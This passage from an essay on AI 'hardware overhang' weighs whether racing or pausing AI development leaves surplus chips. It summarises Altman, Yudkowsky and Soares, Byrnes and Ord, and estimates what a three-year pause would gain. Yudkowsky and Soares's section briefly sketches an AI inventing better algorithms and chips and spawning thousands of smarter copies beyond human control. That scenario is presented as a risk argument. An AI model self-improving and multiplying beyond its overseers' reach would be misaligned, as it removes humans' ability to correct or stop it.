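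The rate of progress, however, could change. A method that overtakes language models while using a small part of the available compute could then scale up very quickly, making progress faster than before. Something like this happened with reasoning training, which started from the level ordinary language models had reached and more than doubled the rate of progress on Epoch AI's index. Progress could also be slower if a successor needed scarce data or different chips, so extending the old trend is only a sensible first guess.

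### Racing, pausing and spare chips

Some people, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, have used overhang to argue for developing AI as fast as possible. They reason that if the most capable systems always need a large share of the world's computing hardware, no breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of fast copies, and society has time to adapt. On this view, a pause is dangerous because spare chips accumulate during it.

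In If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the case for racing "a pretty bad argument". They think intelligence has thresholds. The step from chimpanzees to humans was gradual, but still much too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might be just clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and a thousand faster and smarter AIs could soon follow. They see plenty of room for such improvements, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses as much as a large light bulb. Racing would not prevent a deployment overhang either, because the chips used for training are free to run the AI once training ends.

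*If Anyone Builds It* also objects that racing does not help with safety, because nobody knows how to make an AI care robustly about what its designers want, and building more AIs sooner does not solve that. The book adds that Altman went on to build much more computing hardware, which suggests that he did not take the argument seriously. This criticism is fair, but the argument could be right even if Altman was insincere.

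The case for racing has another flaw, which would matter if language models plateaued. Using every available chip for language models prevents a surplus only while language models are the best use for the chips. If a better method appeared, owners could move the chips to it, and every data centre built in the race would make the jump larger.

The warning about pauses is partly right, but the effect has a limit. Suppose that governments stopped large training runs for three years while the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year. The stock would be 17.6 times as large at the end. If developers used the same share of it as before, the new chips would save them

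log(17.6) / log(4.1) ≈ 2 years

of normal growth in training compute. The pause would still have gained one year, though a sudden increase in compute would follow it. The real increase would probably be smaller if, as Heninger's survey suggests, a ban also reduced purchases of chips.

For a successor, the scope of a pause matters more than its length. A ban on training larger language models would act like an artificial plateau, leaving companies with large clusters and a strong reason to try something else. Byrnes worries that campaigns against language models already help the people he considers most dangerous, the researchers who want to replace those models. These researchers can tell campaigners that they dislike language models too, and many describe their own work with reassuring words such as "controllability" and "robustness". A limit on all large training runs, or on chip production,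 would also hold back a successor that needed a lot of compute. To hold back one that needed only ten H100s, governments would have to restrict small experiments and published papers, which Byrnes thinks is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

Policymakers have to make decisions without knowing how much compute the successor will need or when it will come. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people are not sure when AI will transform the world, and should not be, because the evidence is too thin. Byrnes also gives a wide range, and concludes that whether superintelligence is 5 or 25 years away does not matter much for present decisions, since people should prepare for both.
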